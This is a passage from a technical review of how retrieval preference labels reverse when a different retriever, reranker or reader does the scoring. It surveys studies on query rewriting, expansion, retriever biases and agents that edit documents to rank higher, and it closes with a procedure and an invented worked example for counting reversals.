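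Here the gold label is clear, and on average Contriever scored the wrong document higher. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute this to its training. The original Contriever learned to match segments taken from the same document, and was not trained on questions paired with passages that answer them. It could therefore learn to detect that two texts share a subject without learning what counts as an answer. Developers who label pairs with such a retriever risk recording the wrong document as chosen, though the averages don't show how often.

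### Rewrites that replace a field's own terms

When the candidates are rewrites of a query, changing one technical term can decide the label. In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, Kotte (2026) had the language model Ministral 8B rewrite the queries of three BEIR collections, prompting it to add clarity and context. Kotte then searched with the original and rewritten queries, using two dense retrievers, MPNet and BGE, and a copy of each fine-tuned on financial questions. Across the four retrievers, rewriting lowered nDCG@10 by 9.0% on FiQA, which consists of finance questions, and raised it by 5.1% on TREC-COVID. It made almost no difference on SciFact, which consists of scientific claims.

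One FiQA user asks, "Is it possible to transfer stock into my Roth IRA?" (a Roth IRA is a US retirement account). Ministral replaced "transfer" with "rollover", but the relevant document uses only "transfer", and nDCG@10 under MPNet fell from 1.0 to 0. Ministral also narrowed the query "Tax: 1099 paper form" to one variant of the form, and the score fell from 0.63 to 0. A similar change of wording helped on TREC-COVID, where Ministral replaced "2019-nCOV" with "COVID-19", the name most documents use, and the score rose from 0.32 to 0.87.

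Kotte argues that whether such replacements help or hurt depends on whether they move the query towards the collection's vocabulary or away from it. Replacement alone can't be the cause, since Ministral replaced words in about 96% of the FiQA queries that got worse and about 96% of those that improved. On FiQA, the share of query words that appear in the relevant documents fell from 0.564 to 0.550, a small but statistically significant change.

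The evidence from TREC-COVID is weaker. For each replacement, Kotte divided the new word's frequency in the collection by the old word's. The average ratio was 1,153 for the queries that improved and 2.7 for those that got worse, but a few extreme cases like "COVID-19" account for most of the difference. The medians were 2.5 and 2.0, and queries whose results didn't change had a median of 2.8. The individual examples are convincing, but this measure doesn't separate good rewrites from bad ones. Kotte also tried to predict which rewrites would do harm, but the predictor was only slightly better than chance, even with access to the relevant documents.

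Rewriting mostly changed the two retrievers' scores in the same direction. On FiQA, before any fine-tuning, it lowered MPNet's score by 10.3% and BGE's by 8.7%. The results came closest to conflicting on TREC-COVID with the fine-tuned versions, where MPNet gained 10.6% and BGE lost 0.7%. These are average changes, so they don't show how many pairs reversed, and a loss of 0.7% over 50 queries could easily be chance.

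Kotte's examples show that a label depends on the collection as well as the retriever. "Transfer" beats "rollover" because the relevant page uses the word "transfer". With a different set of help pages, "rollover" could win under the same retriever.

### Expansion that a learned sparse retriever already performs

SPLADE already adds related words to a query, so extra words from a language model might help BM25 but be useless to SPLADE, or even hurt it by outweighing the user's own words. The averages from Bigdeli and colleagues fit this idea, since adding a generated passage raised BM25's results and lowered SPLADE's.

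Barron, Trotter and colleagues (2026) found a different result in *Generated Query Expansion Still Helps Strong Sparse Retrieval*. They tested SPLADE-v3 on three scientific collections with four kinds of generated text: a list of up to twelve search terms, one invented passage, four invented passages, and text based on documents from an initial search. All twelve combinations of text and collection raised average nDCG@10, and eleven of the gains were statistically significant. The largest gain on each collection was 4.8% for NFCorpus, 8.9% for TREC-COVID and 9.5% for SciDocs.

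The way they combined the texts probably matters. SPLADE encoded the original query and the generated text separately. Barron and colleagues scaled each set of word weights to add up to 1 and mixed them:

$$\tilde z=\alpha\,z_{\text{query}}+(1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{added}}$$

The original query's share $\alpha$ was 0.5 or 0.65 in the main tests, and later tests varied it from 0.1 to 0.9. All 90 settings with a share of at least 0.3 beat the unexpanded query, but 11 of the 24 settings with a share of 0.1 or 0.2 did not.

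Changing the share $\alpha$ can reverse the order of a pair of documents. SPLADE's score is a sum of products, so a pair's margin under the mixed query is the same mixture of its margins under the original query and the generated text. (This ignores a cap of 256 words on the mixed query.) Suppose that document A leads by 0.2 under the original query, and document B leads by 0.1 under the generated text. The same retriever then puts A first when $\alpha$ is above one third and B first when it is below.

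This may explain the conflict with the results of Bigdeli and colleagues. They appended the generated passage to the query without reserving a minimum share for the original words, so a long passage can easily outweigh a short query.

Word order made little difference. Barron and colleagues shuffled the generated text, and separately reduced it to plain word counts, and both versions still beat the unexpanded query in every comparison. Most of the improvement therefore came from the added vocabulary. This is surprising because SPLADE already expands queries, but its own expansion evidently leaves out many useful scientific terms.

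The average can rise even when many queries get worse. With the best method on SciDocs, 262 queries improved, 127 got worse and 611 stayed the same. Preference labels from SPLADE alone would therefore favor the expanded query in some pairs and the original in others. Barron and colleagues didn't run BM25 on the same expansions, so their work doesn't show whether the two retrievers would disagree about the same queries.

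### Machine-written text

Several earlier studies found that dense retrievers rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested whether this preference is built into dense retrievers or comes from training. They used two collections, SciFact and a version of Natural Questions, in which Llama 2 had rewritten every passage. They searched the human and machine versions together and computed nDCG twice, first counting only the human versions as relevant and then only the machine versions.

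The measure of preference is the human result minus the machine result, divided by the average of the two. The printed formula divides by the sum, but the reported figures match the average. Positive percentages mean that human text ranks higher. The table gives the values for nDCG@1, which depends only on the top-ranked text.

| Retriever | SciFact | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever before MS MARCO training | +19.9% | +17.7% |
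| Contriever after MS MARCO training | −25.5% | −22.6% |
| E5 before MS MARCO training | −117.2% | +51.0% |
| E5 after MS MARCO training | −37.7% | −17.2% |
| ANCE (trained on MS MARCO) | −47.0% | −26.9% |

Before training on MS MARCO, Contriever on average favoured human-written passages in both collections. Afterwards it favoured machine-written passages in both, so two versions of one retriever can have opposite average preferences on the same texts. E5 had opposite preferences in the two collections before this training and the same preference in both after it, so the direction of the bias can also differ between collections under one version.

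The percentages make the changes look larger than they are. In Natural Questions each question has one relevant passage, so nDCG@1 is the share of questions for which that passage comes first. Before MS MARCO training, Contriever put the human version first for 23.5% of questions and the machine version first for 19.6%. After training, the shares were 25.9% and 32.5%, so the human version went from 3.9 points ahead to 6.6 points behind. For the other questions, an unrelated passage came first, and the figures don't show which version of the right passage ranked higher, so the number of reversed pairs could be large or small.

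Length may also affect the order. In Natural Questions the machine versions are about 13% shorter than the human ones, and dense retrievers tend to rank shorter documents higher. Another explanation, from earlier work, is that retrievers rank text higher when a language model can predict it easily. Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the retrievers' own networks and found that it matched relevance at close to chance level, which counts against that explanation. Training data clearly changes the preference, but it's less clear which property of the machine-written text affects the ranking.

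This bias can have little effect on the query rewriters described earlier, because language models wrote nearly all the candidates. It matters more when a dataset pairs a person's text with a model's, because every pair then contains the same contrast and the reversal rate can rise above one half.

### Negation

A sentence and its negation share most of their words, and a dense retriever may give them nearly identical vectors. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test from documents that support known claims. They used Llama 3.3 to rewrite the supporting passage in each document so that it supported the opposite claim. In one document, the statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" after an infection was changed to say that it "often remains elevated". This produced 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents.

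The table shows how often three retrievers gave the original document the higher score. The smallest edits changed less than 2% of the document.

| Retriever | Smallest edits | All edits |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 83.9% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (dense) | 58.1% | 56.0% |
| Jina v5 small (dense) | 56.3% | 52.2% |

All three retrievers favour the original overall, but the percentages imply that they often order the same pair differently. If BM25 favours the original in 83.9% of a set of pairs and Jina does in 56.3% of the same set, they must disagree on at least 27.6% of the pairs, the difference between the two figures. If their choices were unrelated, they would disagree on about 46%. These are rough estimates, because each retriever's figures cover only the pairs in which both documents reached its top 1,000 results, and those pairs differ between retrievers.

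Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that BM25 distinguishes the two versions better. BM25's formula uses only word counts and document length, so it more likely scored the versions differently because the edits removed some of the query's words than because it recognises negation. The dense retrievers' typical margins were only about 0.01, so their labels on these pairs would be close to random.

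The higher score isn't always the better one here either. The queries are broad topics, and the benchmark treats both versions as evidence that a search system should find. A preference pair built from the two would record a choice that the query never asked for. (The edits are also imperfect. Of two people who checked 120 pairs, one judged that the edited document had stopped supporting the original claim in 88% of cases, and the other in only 58%.)

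### Answers the model already knows

The language models inside dense retrievers learned many facts before retrieval training, and those facts can affect the scores. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested this with one-sentence passages. For a query about Mukul Roy's citizenship, one passage says he "has citizenship in India" and the other says Bulgaria. Both address the query equally well and differ only in the country.

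They first measured which country each retriever's network gave a higher probability as the ending of a sentence such as "Mukul Roy is a citizen of". They kept examples where the more likely country was also the answer in the database, and sampled 1,000 for each of eight dense retrievers. Every retriever gave the more likely answer the higher score in most pairs, from 62.5% for DPR, an early dense retriever, to 94.6% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The more strongly the network favored an answer, the larger the score difference tended to be.

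All eight retrievers therefore tend to rank these pairs in the same order. Avigad and colleagues didn't test BM25, but its formula gives an exact tie because the query contains neither country and the two passages have the same length. A dense retriever would confidently label such pairs, while BM25 would give them no label.

A harder test paired a passage containing the familiar answer with one making the right kind of statement. For a question about Roy's citizenship, the first passage said that he died in India and the second that he has citizenship in Bulgaria. On citizenship questions, DPR scored the first kind of passage higher in 36.6% of cases and Qwen3-Embedding-8B did so in 65.0%, so DPR usually ranked the second kind higher and Qwen3-Embedding-8B the first. For questions about a person's native language, the figures were 0.9% and 88.1%. Avigad and colleagues drew a separate sample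 for each retriever, so these figures don't measure how often the order of the same pair reverses, but sampling differences are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Retrievers' networks may also favour different answers. From the same pool of 20,000 examples, DPR's network favoured the database answer in 15,929 cases and Contriever's in 11,734, so in at least 4,195 cases DPR's did and Contriever's did not. The two retrievers seem most likely to order a pair differently in these cases, but the selection rule kept those cases out of Contriever's sample, so the experiment doesn't test this. Networks could also differ on facts that change over time if one learned the old answer and another learned the new one.

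### Length and position

Dense retrievers tend to score short documents higher, probably because a single vector represents the whole text, so extra material dilutes the relevant part. Fayyaz and colleagues compared a single sentence containing the answer with the same sentence followed by the rest of its article, and the short version scored higher on average. BM25 also penalises long documents. The two can still order a particular pair differently if one penalises length more strongly, but no experiment here shows one favouring short documents and the other favouring long ones.

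Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated these tests in *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) on six dense retrievers, with 200 pairs for each bias. They report that each bias had a consistent direction across the six. The preference for short documents was the strongest, with an average t-statistic of 15.6 (ignoring sign), compared with 5.3 for the preference for information near the beginning and 5.2 for the preference for documents that repeat the name in the query.

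Rewriting the query weakened these biases in one retriever and strengthened them in another. When Goyal and colleagues added an invented passage to the query, the average t-statistic over the four biases they tested fell from 10.7 to 4.6 for Dragon but rose from 4.1 to 7.9 for CoCoDR. Rewriting queries before labelling documents could therefore increase or reduce agreement between two retrievers, depending on which two are used.

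A simple rewrite without the added passage lowered the average t-statistic across all six retrievers from 8.7 to 4.0. Goyal and colleagues suggest that part of this drop comes from noisier margins. Noise lowers a t-statistic without removing the bias, and the scores became more closely related to where the answer appears and how often query words recur. Noise also lowers the correlation between two scorers, which would produce more reversals.

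Position is a clearer source of disagreement between types of retriever. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) tested retrievers on documents whose relevant part came early or late. Dense retrievers did much worse when it came late, as did ColBERT-style models, which keep a separate vector for each word. BM25 and rerankers were largely unaffected, in BM25's case because its formula counts a word equally wherever it appears. If two documents differ only in the order of their sentences, BM25 scores them equally, while a dense retriever usually ranks the one that starts with the answer higher. If the document with the later answer also contains one more query word, BM25 is likely to rank that document higher, and the two retrievers can then order the pair differently.

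The effect is largest in long documents. *PosIR* (2026), a benchmark that separates the effect of position from that of length, found that position bias grows as documents get longer, both within one language and when the query and document are in different languages. Pairs of short query rewrites are less exposed to it than pairs of whole documents. (AI judges have a position bias of another kind, which concerns the order in which they read two answers.)

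Two dense retrievers can also have opposite position biases. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, fine-tuned eight pretrained models on artificial data in which the relevant passage always came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. The resulting rankings favoured the position used in training, so two copies of the same model can favour opposite ends of a document. Training on a balanced mixture of positions reduced sensitivity to position by 56% to 87%. However, the skewed training sets were deliberately extreme, and the retrievers that Fayyaz and colleagues tested all favoured the beginning.

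When several biases favor the same document, retrievers can agree almost perfectly and still be wrong. Fayyaz and colleagues built 250 pairs in which one document was short, repeated the name from the query and lacked the answer, while the other contained the answer in the middle of unrelated sentences. The original Contriever scored the document with the answer higher in 0.4% of pairs, and Dragon+ did so in 1.2%, so they agreed on the wrong document in at least 98.4% of pairs.

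## Measured effects of changing the scorer

Most tests with a second scorer compare average results, so they show whether a gain shrinks or changes sign, but not how many pairs reverse. *Preference Is Not Intervention* (Zhou, 2026) counts reversals, but its scorers were language models answering questions, not retrievers.

### The same rewrites under BM25, SPLADE and BGE

Bigdeli and colleagues tested ten rewriting methods on nine collections. Three of the methods add keywords to the query, five add invented passages or answers, and two also draw on documents from a first search. GPT-4.1 wrote the rewrites, and all three retrievers received the same text.

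Rewriting raised BM25's average nDCG@10 in 88 of the 90 combinations of method and collection. It lowered SPLADE's average in 69 of those 88 and BGE's in 28. The table shows the change in nDCG@10 for four combinations.

| Added text | Collection | BM25 | SPLADE | BGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords from ten differently worded prompts | TREC-COVID | +0.158 | −0.054 | +0.019 |
| Keywords from one prompt | DBPedia (encyclopedia) | +0.060 | −0.043 | −0.082 |
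| Rewrites based on the first ten results | TREC 2020 web search | +0.173 | −0.081 | +0.038 |
| Five invented passages | News | +0.121 | +0.025 | +0.048 |

The average gains reverse in the first three rows and only shrink in the last. SPLADE's losses depend heavily on the collection. Most methods still helped it on SciFact and the news collection, but on the other seven collections, only one of the 70 combinations of method and collection did. All ten methods hurt BGE on ArguAna, a collection of arguments, and six hurt it on DBPedia.

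The signs of some of these effects depend on a doubtful baseline. On DL-HARD, a set of 50 difficult web queries, BGE found only 23% of the relevant documents in its top 1,000 with the original queries, compared with 83% to 87% after rewriting by any of the ten methods. BM25 found 68% with the same original queries, so BGE's baseline run was probably faulty. The low baseline also distorts BGE's overall average, which rises with all ten methods if DL-HARD is included but falls with three of them if it is not. Excluding DL-HARD turns the average gain of 0.005 for the single-prompt keywords into a loss of 0.020.

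BM25's baseline on ArguAna may be wrong too. The original queries score 0.300, while nine of the ten methods score between 0.397 and 0.412, a surprisingly narrow range for such different additions. The main result still holds without these two collections. Of the 69 combinations that improve under BM25, 50 get worse under SPLADE and 18, about a quarter, get worse under BGE.

Five of the nine collections have fewer than 60 queries, so a small difference that changes sign in any one of them could be due to chance. The 90 combinations aren't independent tests, because they reuse the same queries. But SPLADE's losses recur across seven collections, including some with hundreds of queries, which is hard to attribute to chance.

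These figures compare a rewrite with the original query, whereas RetPO's pairs contain two rewrites. The published averages for ten methods allow a rough comparison between rewrites, since the methods form 45 pairs that can be ranked under each retriever. Excluding ties, BM25 and BGE rank 6 of 44 pairs in opposite orders. BM25 and SPLADE do so for 21 of 43, about as many as if their rankings were unrelated. SPLADE's averages all lie between 0.495 and 0.521, so many of its reversals involve tiny differences. These counts compare averages for whole methods, and the reversal rate for individual rewrites could be higher or lower.

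### Weak retrievers gain more

An earlier study of many more retrievers also found that the average gain changed sign depending on the retriever. *When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?* (Weller, Lo and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of expanding queries or documents on 12 datasets with 24 retrieval models. The better a model did without expansion, the less it gained from it. Expansion improved the scores of weaker models but generally lowered those of stronger ones.

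Weller and colleagues suggest that the text added by expansion contains both useful information and noise. A weak retriever benefits because it finds relevant documents it would otherwise miss. A strong one already finds them, and the noise makes it harder to tell the best documents from others that look similar. They recommend expansion for weak models, or for datasets whose format differs greatly from the training data.

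Part of this pattern arises because the gain is the new score minus the old one, so a model whose old score is too high by chance will appear to gain too little. That would strengthen the correlation, but it is unlikely to explain why expansion generally harmed the strong models.

A scorer's strength doesn't fully explain the results of Bigdeli and colleagues. Without DL-HARD, the original queries average 0.439 under BM25, 0.559 under SPLADE and 0.599 under BGE. If only strength mattered, BGE's scores should have dropped most often, but SPLADE's did. On TREC-COVID, BGE has the higher starting score (0.781 against 0.727), yet all ten methods lowered SPLADE's score and only three lowered BGE's. The difference may come from SPLADE's built-in expansion, the weight left to the original query, or both.

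Changing the scorer is therefore likely to shift preference labels in a consistent direction. If each pair contains an original query and an expanded one, BM25's labels will tend to favour the expansion, and a stronger retriever's labels will favour the original more often. The reversal rate could then exceed one half.

### DeepRetrieval's "retriever-agnostic" training

Training a rewriter separately for each retriever should remove this mismatch. *DeepRetrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter language model to write queries. A retriever searches with each query, and training makes high-scoring queries more likely. For ordinary document search, the score is nDCG. This method stores no preference pairs, but which queries count as better still depends on the retriever.

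Jiang and colleagues report gains with BM25 and three dense retrievers, and call their framework "retriever-agnostic". The term fits the training method, but they don't show that one trained rewriter works with every retriever. For BM25, they prompt the model to use logical operators such as AND and OR. For dense retrievers, they prompt it to keep the original query and add related information only if it would help. The reward also comes from the retriever in use. So they evidently trained separate rewriters for BM25 and the dense retrievers, and they report no test of a rewriter trained for one kind with the other.

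In one of their examples, BM25 returned mostly pages about unemployment for the claim "Ron Dennis is unemployed". The trained rewriter turned the claim into a string of logical conditions that repeats the name four times, and the page on Ron Dennis, a former head of the McLaren racing team, moved to first place. BM25 adds up the scores of the query's words, so repeating the name gives it more weight relative to "unemployed". In another example, the rewriter for dense retrieval left the question "Who is older, Annie Morton or Terry Richardson?" unchanged. GPT-4o added phrases about birth dates, and nDCG@10 fell from 0.88 to 0.

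Training raised nDCG@10, averaged over eight collections, by 8.3 points out of 100 with BM25 and by 1.5 points with the dense retrievers, so the gain shrank but did not reverse. Jiang and colleagues note that BGE, one of the dense retrievers, had already been trained on data from several of the test collections, which left little room for improvement. Contriever, which had no such training, gained 5.0 points on a set of science questions, compared with 2.3 for BM25.

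In *Rethinking On-policy Optimization for Query Augmentation*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment under more controlled conditions. With BM25, they found much smaller gains on some of the same collections, mainly because their original queries scored higher. The table gives nDCG@10 out of 100 for the 3-billion-parameter rewriter.

| Collection | Jiang and colleagues, before and after | Xu and colleagues, before and after |
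|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (nutrition and medicine) | 14.7 → 34.0 | 32.5 → 34.3 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 44.2 → 66.4 | 65.1 → 72.3 |
| SciFact | 57.3 → 64.6 | 66.5 → 66.9 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 61.1 → 63.1 | 63.3 → 64.5 |

The two trained rewriters reach almost the same score on NFCorpus, but the gain is 19.3 points in one study and 1.8 in the other because the studies' baselines differ. The baseline can determine whether a result counts as a gain or a loss. Jiang and colleagues also tested untrained models on FEVER. Nine of ten set-ups beat their BM25 baseline of 44.2, but none reached the baseline of 65.1 that Xu and colleagues measured.

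Xu and colleagues trained a separate rewriter for each dataset and retriever, so the rewards always came from the retriever used in the test. They also prompted GPT-4o-mini, without any training, to invent a passage and append it to the query. The table shows average scores out of 100 for the original queries, the trained 7-billion-parameter rewriter and the prompted GPT-4o-mini. The score is the percentage of questions with an answer in the top 20 passages for the question-answering datasets, and nDCG@10 for the others.

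| Task | Retriever | Original query | Trained rewriter | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three question-answering datasets | BM25 | 70.2 | 75.6 | 78.2 |
| Three question-answering datasets | E5 | 79.9 | 79.8 | 79.7 |
| Eight other collections | BM25 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Eight other collections | Contriever | 56.0 | 57.5 | 56.6 |

The trained rewriter improved BM25 by 5.4 points on the question-answering datasets. E5 dropped by 0.1, which is too small to count as a reversed gain. On the other collections the rewriter helped both retrievers, but FEVER alone accounts for three quarters of Contriever's gain. The prompt used a larger language model, so it is not a fair test of whether training is worthwhile.

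Each rewriter was trained on its own retriever's scores, so labels from the wrong retriever can't explain the small gains under dense retrieval. In other studies, if a rewriter trained on BM25's labels gains little under a dense retriever, the cause may be reversed labels or that no rewriter would have gained much.

On Natural Questions, the prompt raised BM25's success rate from 63.0% to 80.7%, so at least 17.7% of the questions went from failure to success. E5 already succeeded on 86.1% with the original query, so at most 13.9% could improve. For some questions, then, the rewrite scores higher than the original under BM25 but ties with it or scores lower under E5. Ties are likely to be common, because E5 often succeeds with both versions. A developer who drops ties would lose those pairs but wouldn't reverse their labels.

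Xu and colleagues also tested searches for software tools that an AI agent can call. They rewarded the rewriter when all the tools needed for a task appeared in the top ten results. With BM25, the 3-billion-parameter rewriter raised this measure from 29.4 to 32.3. With the dense retriever, it raised the measure only from 29.6 to 29.9, and the 7-billion-parameter rewriter lowered it to 29.4. The paper identifies the dense retriever as E5 in its set-up but as Contriever in its results. If the rewriters were trained with one and tested with the other, the dense-retriever figures would measure transfer between retrievers rather than how well training works with a dense retriever.

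### Editing documents to suit one ranker

Website owners want their pages to rank higher and can use language models to edit them. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) trained such editing agents on preference pairs from one ranker and tested them under others. Unlike the query rewriters, these agents compete directly with one another.

For each of 450 training queries, five copies of a language model start with the same document and edit it over 30 rounds. After each round, the copies receive the ranker's ordering of their versions, but not the scores. The top version in each round becomes the chosen candidate in a pair and the bottom version the rejected one, which gives up to 13,500 pairs for DPO.

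In the tests, a trained agent based on an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model faced untrained agents based on other models. They competed for 30 rounds on each of 50 new queries, and an agent won a round if its document ranked first. With five agents, each would win 20% of the rounds by chance. The two versions of E5 in the table are the model before and after training on labelled data.

| Ranker in training | Ranker in the test | Trained agent's wins | Best untrained agent's wins |
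|---|---|---|---|
| E5, before | E5, before | 60% | 11% |
| E5, before | E5, after | 27% | 20% |
| E5, before | Contriever | 28% | 25% |
| E5, before | BM25 | 29% | 21% |
| Contriever | E5, before | 50% | 15% |
| Contriever | E5, after | 44% | 17% |
| Contriever | BM25 | 58% | 12% |

The agent trained with the earlier E5 beat chance under every ranker tested, by 40 points under that E5 but by only 7 to 9 points under the others. Under Contriever, its lead over the best untrained agent was not statistically significant. The agent trained with Contriever did much better under rankers it wasn't trained with, beating chance by 24 to 38 points. The main results don't include its score under Contriever, so they don't show how much it lost when the ranker changed.

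A similar design didn't guarantee better transfer between scorers. The two versions of E5 share an architecture, yet the first agent did no better under the later version than under BM25, which works quite differently. Labelled training evidently changed which texts E5 scored highly, as it did for Contriever in the experiments on machine-written text.

Transfer also worked much better from Contriever to the earlier E5 than the reverse. The agent trained with Contriever took 50% of the wins under E5, while the agent trained with E5 took 28% under Contriever. On a fixed set of pairs, two rankers disagree equally often whichever one supplied the labels, so a single reversal rate can't predict both results. The training pairs did differ, because each ranker guided its own competitions, which led the agents to write different documents. Mordo and colleagues suggest that some rankers give more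 general training signals. With only one agent for each training ranker, chance differences between training runs could also explain part of the gap.

Annotators judged the trained agent's documents more relevant than the untrained agents' in the first round, although the difference had shrunk by the thirtieth. Improved relevance should help under most rankers, unlike a habit that suits only E5. The wins that survived the change of ranker may therefore come mostly from improved relevance, but Mordo and colleagues didn't separate the two effects.

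Mordo and colleagues also made training pairs without a competition. They had the model edit one document five ways, then paired the best edit with the worst. An agent trained on these pairs won 29% of rounds under its own ranker, while the agent trained on competitions won 60%. They conclude that an agent must learn both to respond to opponents and to score well with the ranker. But this method produced one pair per query, or 450 in all, so the amount of data may explain some of the difference.

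### Changing only the reader

Zhou tested a different kind of scorer, the reader, which is the language model that answers a question from retrieved documents. AdaQR also relies on a reader, because its labels depend on the probability Mistral assigns to the right answer. Zhou changed the reader and kept the questions, documents and prompt the same.

The main experiment used nine readers, from small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.6-Luna. Each answered 100 questions with eight documents per question, then answered again with each document removed in turn. Word overlap with the correct answer, measured as F1, gave the score. The effect of a document $d$ is

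$$U(d)=\text{F1}(\text{all eight documents})-\text{F1}(\text{all except } d)$$

$U(d)$ is the margin between two candidates, the set of documents with $d$ and the set without it. A positive value means that $d$ helped. If $U(d)$ is positive for one reader and negative for another, the preference between the two sets reverses.

The nine readers form 36 pairs, and comparing each pair on 800 documents gives 28,800 comparisons. The document affected both readers in 3,206 comparisons, and in 1,067 of those the effects had opposite signs, a reversal rate of 33.3% (95% confidence interval 28.3% to 37.7%). In another 8,348 comparisons, the document affected only one of the two readers.

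If a developer labeled these pairs with one reader and checked them with another, the second reader would, on average, confirm 29% of the labels, contradict 14% and give a tie for the other 57%. The reversal rate leaves out ties, so on its own it doesn't show how few labels a second reader would confirm.

A disagreement rate of one third could be due to chance. If documents help more often than they harm, two readers with unrelated reactions will still often agree. If 79% of the effects are positive for each reader, for example, they would disagree on $2\times0.79\times0.21$, or 33%, of the documents. Comparing the observed rate with chance would require knowing each reader's share of positive effects.

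Two readers can also rank documents identically and still disagree about which ones help. The table illustrates this with invented effects for six documents.

| Reader | Doc. 1 | Doc. 2 | Doc. 3 | Doc. 4 | Doc. 5 | Doc. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| B | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

Both readers rank the documents in the same order, but documents 3 and 4 help A and harm B. Each document's effect is 0.3 lower for B than for A. This difference cancels out when two documents are compared, because the comparison depends only on $U(d_1)-U(d_2)$, but it can change the choice of whether to include a document at all, which depends on whether $U(d)$ is above zero. In this example, a dataset that pairs documents with each other would have no reversals, while one that pairs each document with its absence would have a reversal rate of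 one third. Zhou's 33.3% is the second kind of rate, so it doesn't measure how often readers would reverse a preference between two documents.

Zhou also tested whether readers that are similar on some questions are also similar on others. For each pair of readers, Zhou measured how similar their rankings were on each half of the questions. The correlation between the two sets of measurements shows how stable the similarities are. Zhou repeated this for the signs, using only documents that affected both readers. The last column of the table gives the correlation expected if agreement on signs were completely stable but the data had just as few usable cases.

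| Questions | Rankings | Signs | Signs, if completely stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions and HotpotQA | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| RAMDocs (some documents mislead) | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| RAGuard (true-or-false claims) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Readers with similar rankings on one set of questions therefore tended to have similar rankings on another, but similarity in signs carried over much less on open-ended questions. A small change can switch an effect near zero from help to harm, yet may barely affect the ranking. Scarce data also explains part of the weak result for signs, and nearly all of it on RAMDocs, where the observed 0.35 is close to the 0.38 expected from stable signs. The evidence for unstable signs is stronger in the first row.

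Signs were much more stable for true-or-false claims. Zhou suggests this is because a reader has fewer ways to react when only two answers are possible. Zhou tested this by giving the readers two options for each RAMDocs question. The correlation for signs rose from 0.35 to 0.48, but the uncertainty range for the increase included zero.

On average, readers scored only 0.031 higher in F1 with the documents that had helped them than with those that had helped other readers. Even this difference may be an overestimate, because Zhou chose and tested the documents on the same data, so chance results inflate the score for a reader's own selection. Reversals can evidently be common while the average loss stays small, especially if many of them involve documents with little effect.

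### No direct count for stored training pairs

No published study appears to have rescored a stored set of training pairs with a second retriever and counted how many preferences reversed. Zhou's count comes closest, but it concerns readers and the removal of single documents. Tests of retriever upgrades count the queries that get worse. They compare two retrievers on one query, whereas counting reversals requires comparing two candidates under each retriever.

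Most of the data needed to count reversals directly already exist. Bigdeli and colleagues have released the ranked results behind their averages. With these and the relevance judgements, anyone could score each query and count how often BM25 and SPLADE disagree about whether a rewrite is better than the original. They could also use these files to calculate a reversal rate for pairs of rewrites, which are closer to RetPO's training data. PRISM, a public preference dataset, records the document sets that seven readers preferred for overlapping sets of questions. Zhou compared the readers' rankings in PRISM as a further test of stability. Counting reversed pairs in it would measure disagreement between readers, not retrievers.

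## How to detect reversals across scorers

A developer can count the reversals in a stored dataset by rescoring its pairs with another scorer. The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the stored pairs and keep it fixed from then on.
2. Run the original scorer again and check that it reproduces the stored labels. If it doesn't, some apparent reversals will come from changed settings.
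3. Score both candidates in every pair with at least one other scorer.
4. Set a tie rule for each scorer, meaning the smallest margin that counts as a preference.
5. Count the pairs that keep their order, reverse or tie.
6. Calculate the reversal rate for each domain, and for narrow and wide margins, with a confidence interval around each rate.

A reversal rate applies only to the kind of pair it was measured on, so the sample has to resemble the data the developer cares about. Li calculates that 738 independent pairs are enough to estimate an agreement rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and 4,612 are enough to estimate it to within 2. These figures come from a worst-case bound, and about half as many pairs are usually enough. Each domain needs its own sample of that size.

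### Choosing another scorer

If the developer knows which retriever the finished system will use, that is the one to test. Otherwise, the most useful scorers are those that make different mistakes from the original. Differences in architecture and training data are only a rough guide to which scorers will do so.

In *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, Velev (2026) listed the worst queries for each of 33 retrievers, meaning the 10% whose first relevant document ranked lowest. The overlap between two retrievers is the number of queries on both lists divided by the number on either. On MS MARCO, it was about 0.6 for BM25 and DeepCT, which sets word weights with a neural network but still searches with BM25. It was about 0.5 among general-purpose dense models, so two of them typically shared two thirds of their worst queries. SPLADE-v3 matches words, but its worst queries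 were similar to those of most dense retrievers. Velev recommends that teams combining retrievers measure the overlap instead of inferring it from architecture, and the same advice makes sense for comparing scorers.

Low overlap can also mean that a scorer is inaccurate. The three weakest retrievers had an overlap of only about 0.1 with most of the others, close to the roughly 0.05 expected from two random lists. Scorers that weak would reverse many labels by mistake. The developer should first use some gold labels to check that a scorer is competent on the material, and then look for low overlap.

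### An invented example

Suppose a dense retriever trained on web searches has labelled a set of document pairs. A developer uses a reranker, which scores documents from 0 to 1, to rescore 1,000 pairs from web searches and 500 from legal questions. A pair counts as a tie if its two reranker scores differ by less than 0.01. The counts are invented.

| Domain | Same order | Reversed | Tied | Reversal rate | 95% interval |
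|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search (in-domain) | 690 | 190 | 120 | 21.6% | 19.0–24.4% |
| Legal (out-of-domain) | 264 | 176 | 60 | 40.0% | 35.5–44.6% |

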